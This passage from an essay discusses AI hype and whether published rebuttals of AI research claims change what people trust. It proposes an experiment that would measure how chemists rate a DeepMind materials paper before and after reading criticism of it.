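Green (2026) argues in *Deconstructing AI Hype* that correcting inaccurate claims misses the point. In Green's view, hype does harm by concentrating money and power in the AI industry, and people should respond by organising against it. If Green is right, a rebuttal in *Nature* would change little even if everyone read it. But organisers also need to know which systems work, because a campaign against a hospital's sepsis alarm has a much stronger case if the alarm misses two thirds of patients with sepsis.

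### The experiment nobody has run

None of this evidence shows whether a published rebuttal changes what people believe. A study would need to measure readers' trust before and after they see a rebuttal, and no such study of an AI dispute appears to exist.

It would not be hard to test how published criticism affects trust in a company's research. Researchers could show materials chemists the summary of DeepMind's crystal paper and ask how credible it is. They could then give some of the chemists the published criticism, others the criticism with the company's reply, and the rest an unrelated article, before asking everyone again. Asking about a new paper from the same company would show whether any loss of trust extends to its other work. The margins of error in the Dutch study suggest that about 400 people, split between two groups, would be enough to detect a change of roughly half a point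 on a ten-point scale, so three groups would need more. As in the French and Dutch studies, participants should not know the purpose in advance.

Anthropic plans to repeat its public survey regularly, which will show whether trust in AI companies rises or falls. Any change will be hard to link to a scientific dispute, though, because layoffs, lawsuits and new products will also affect the answers. Nobody has measured whether people trust a company more after outsiders confirm a result that critics had doubted.
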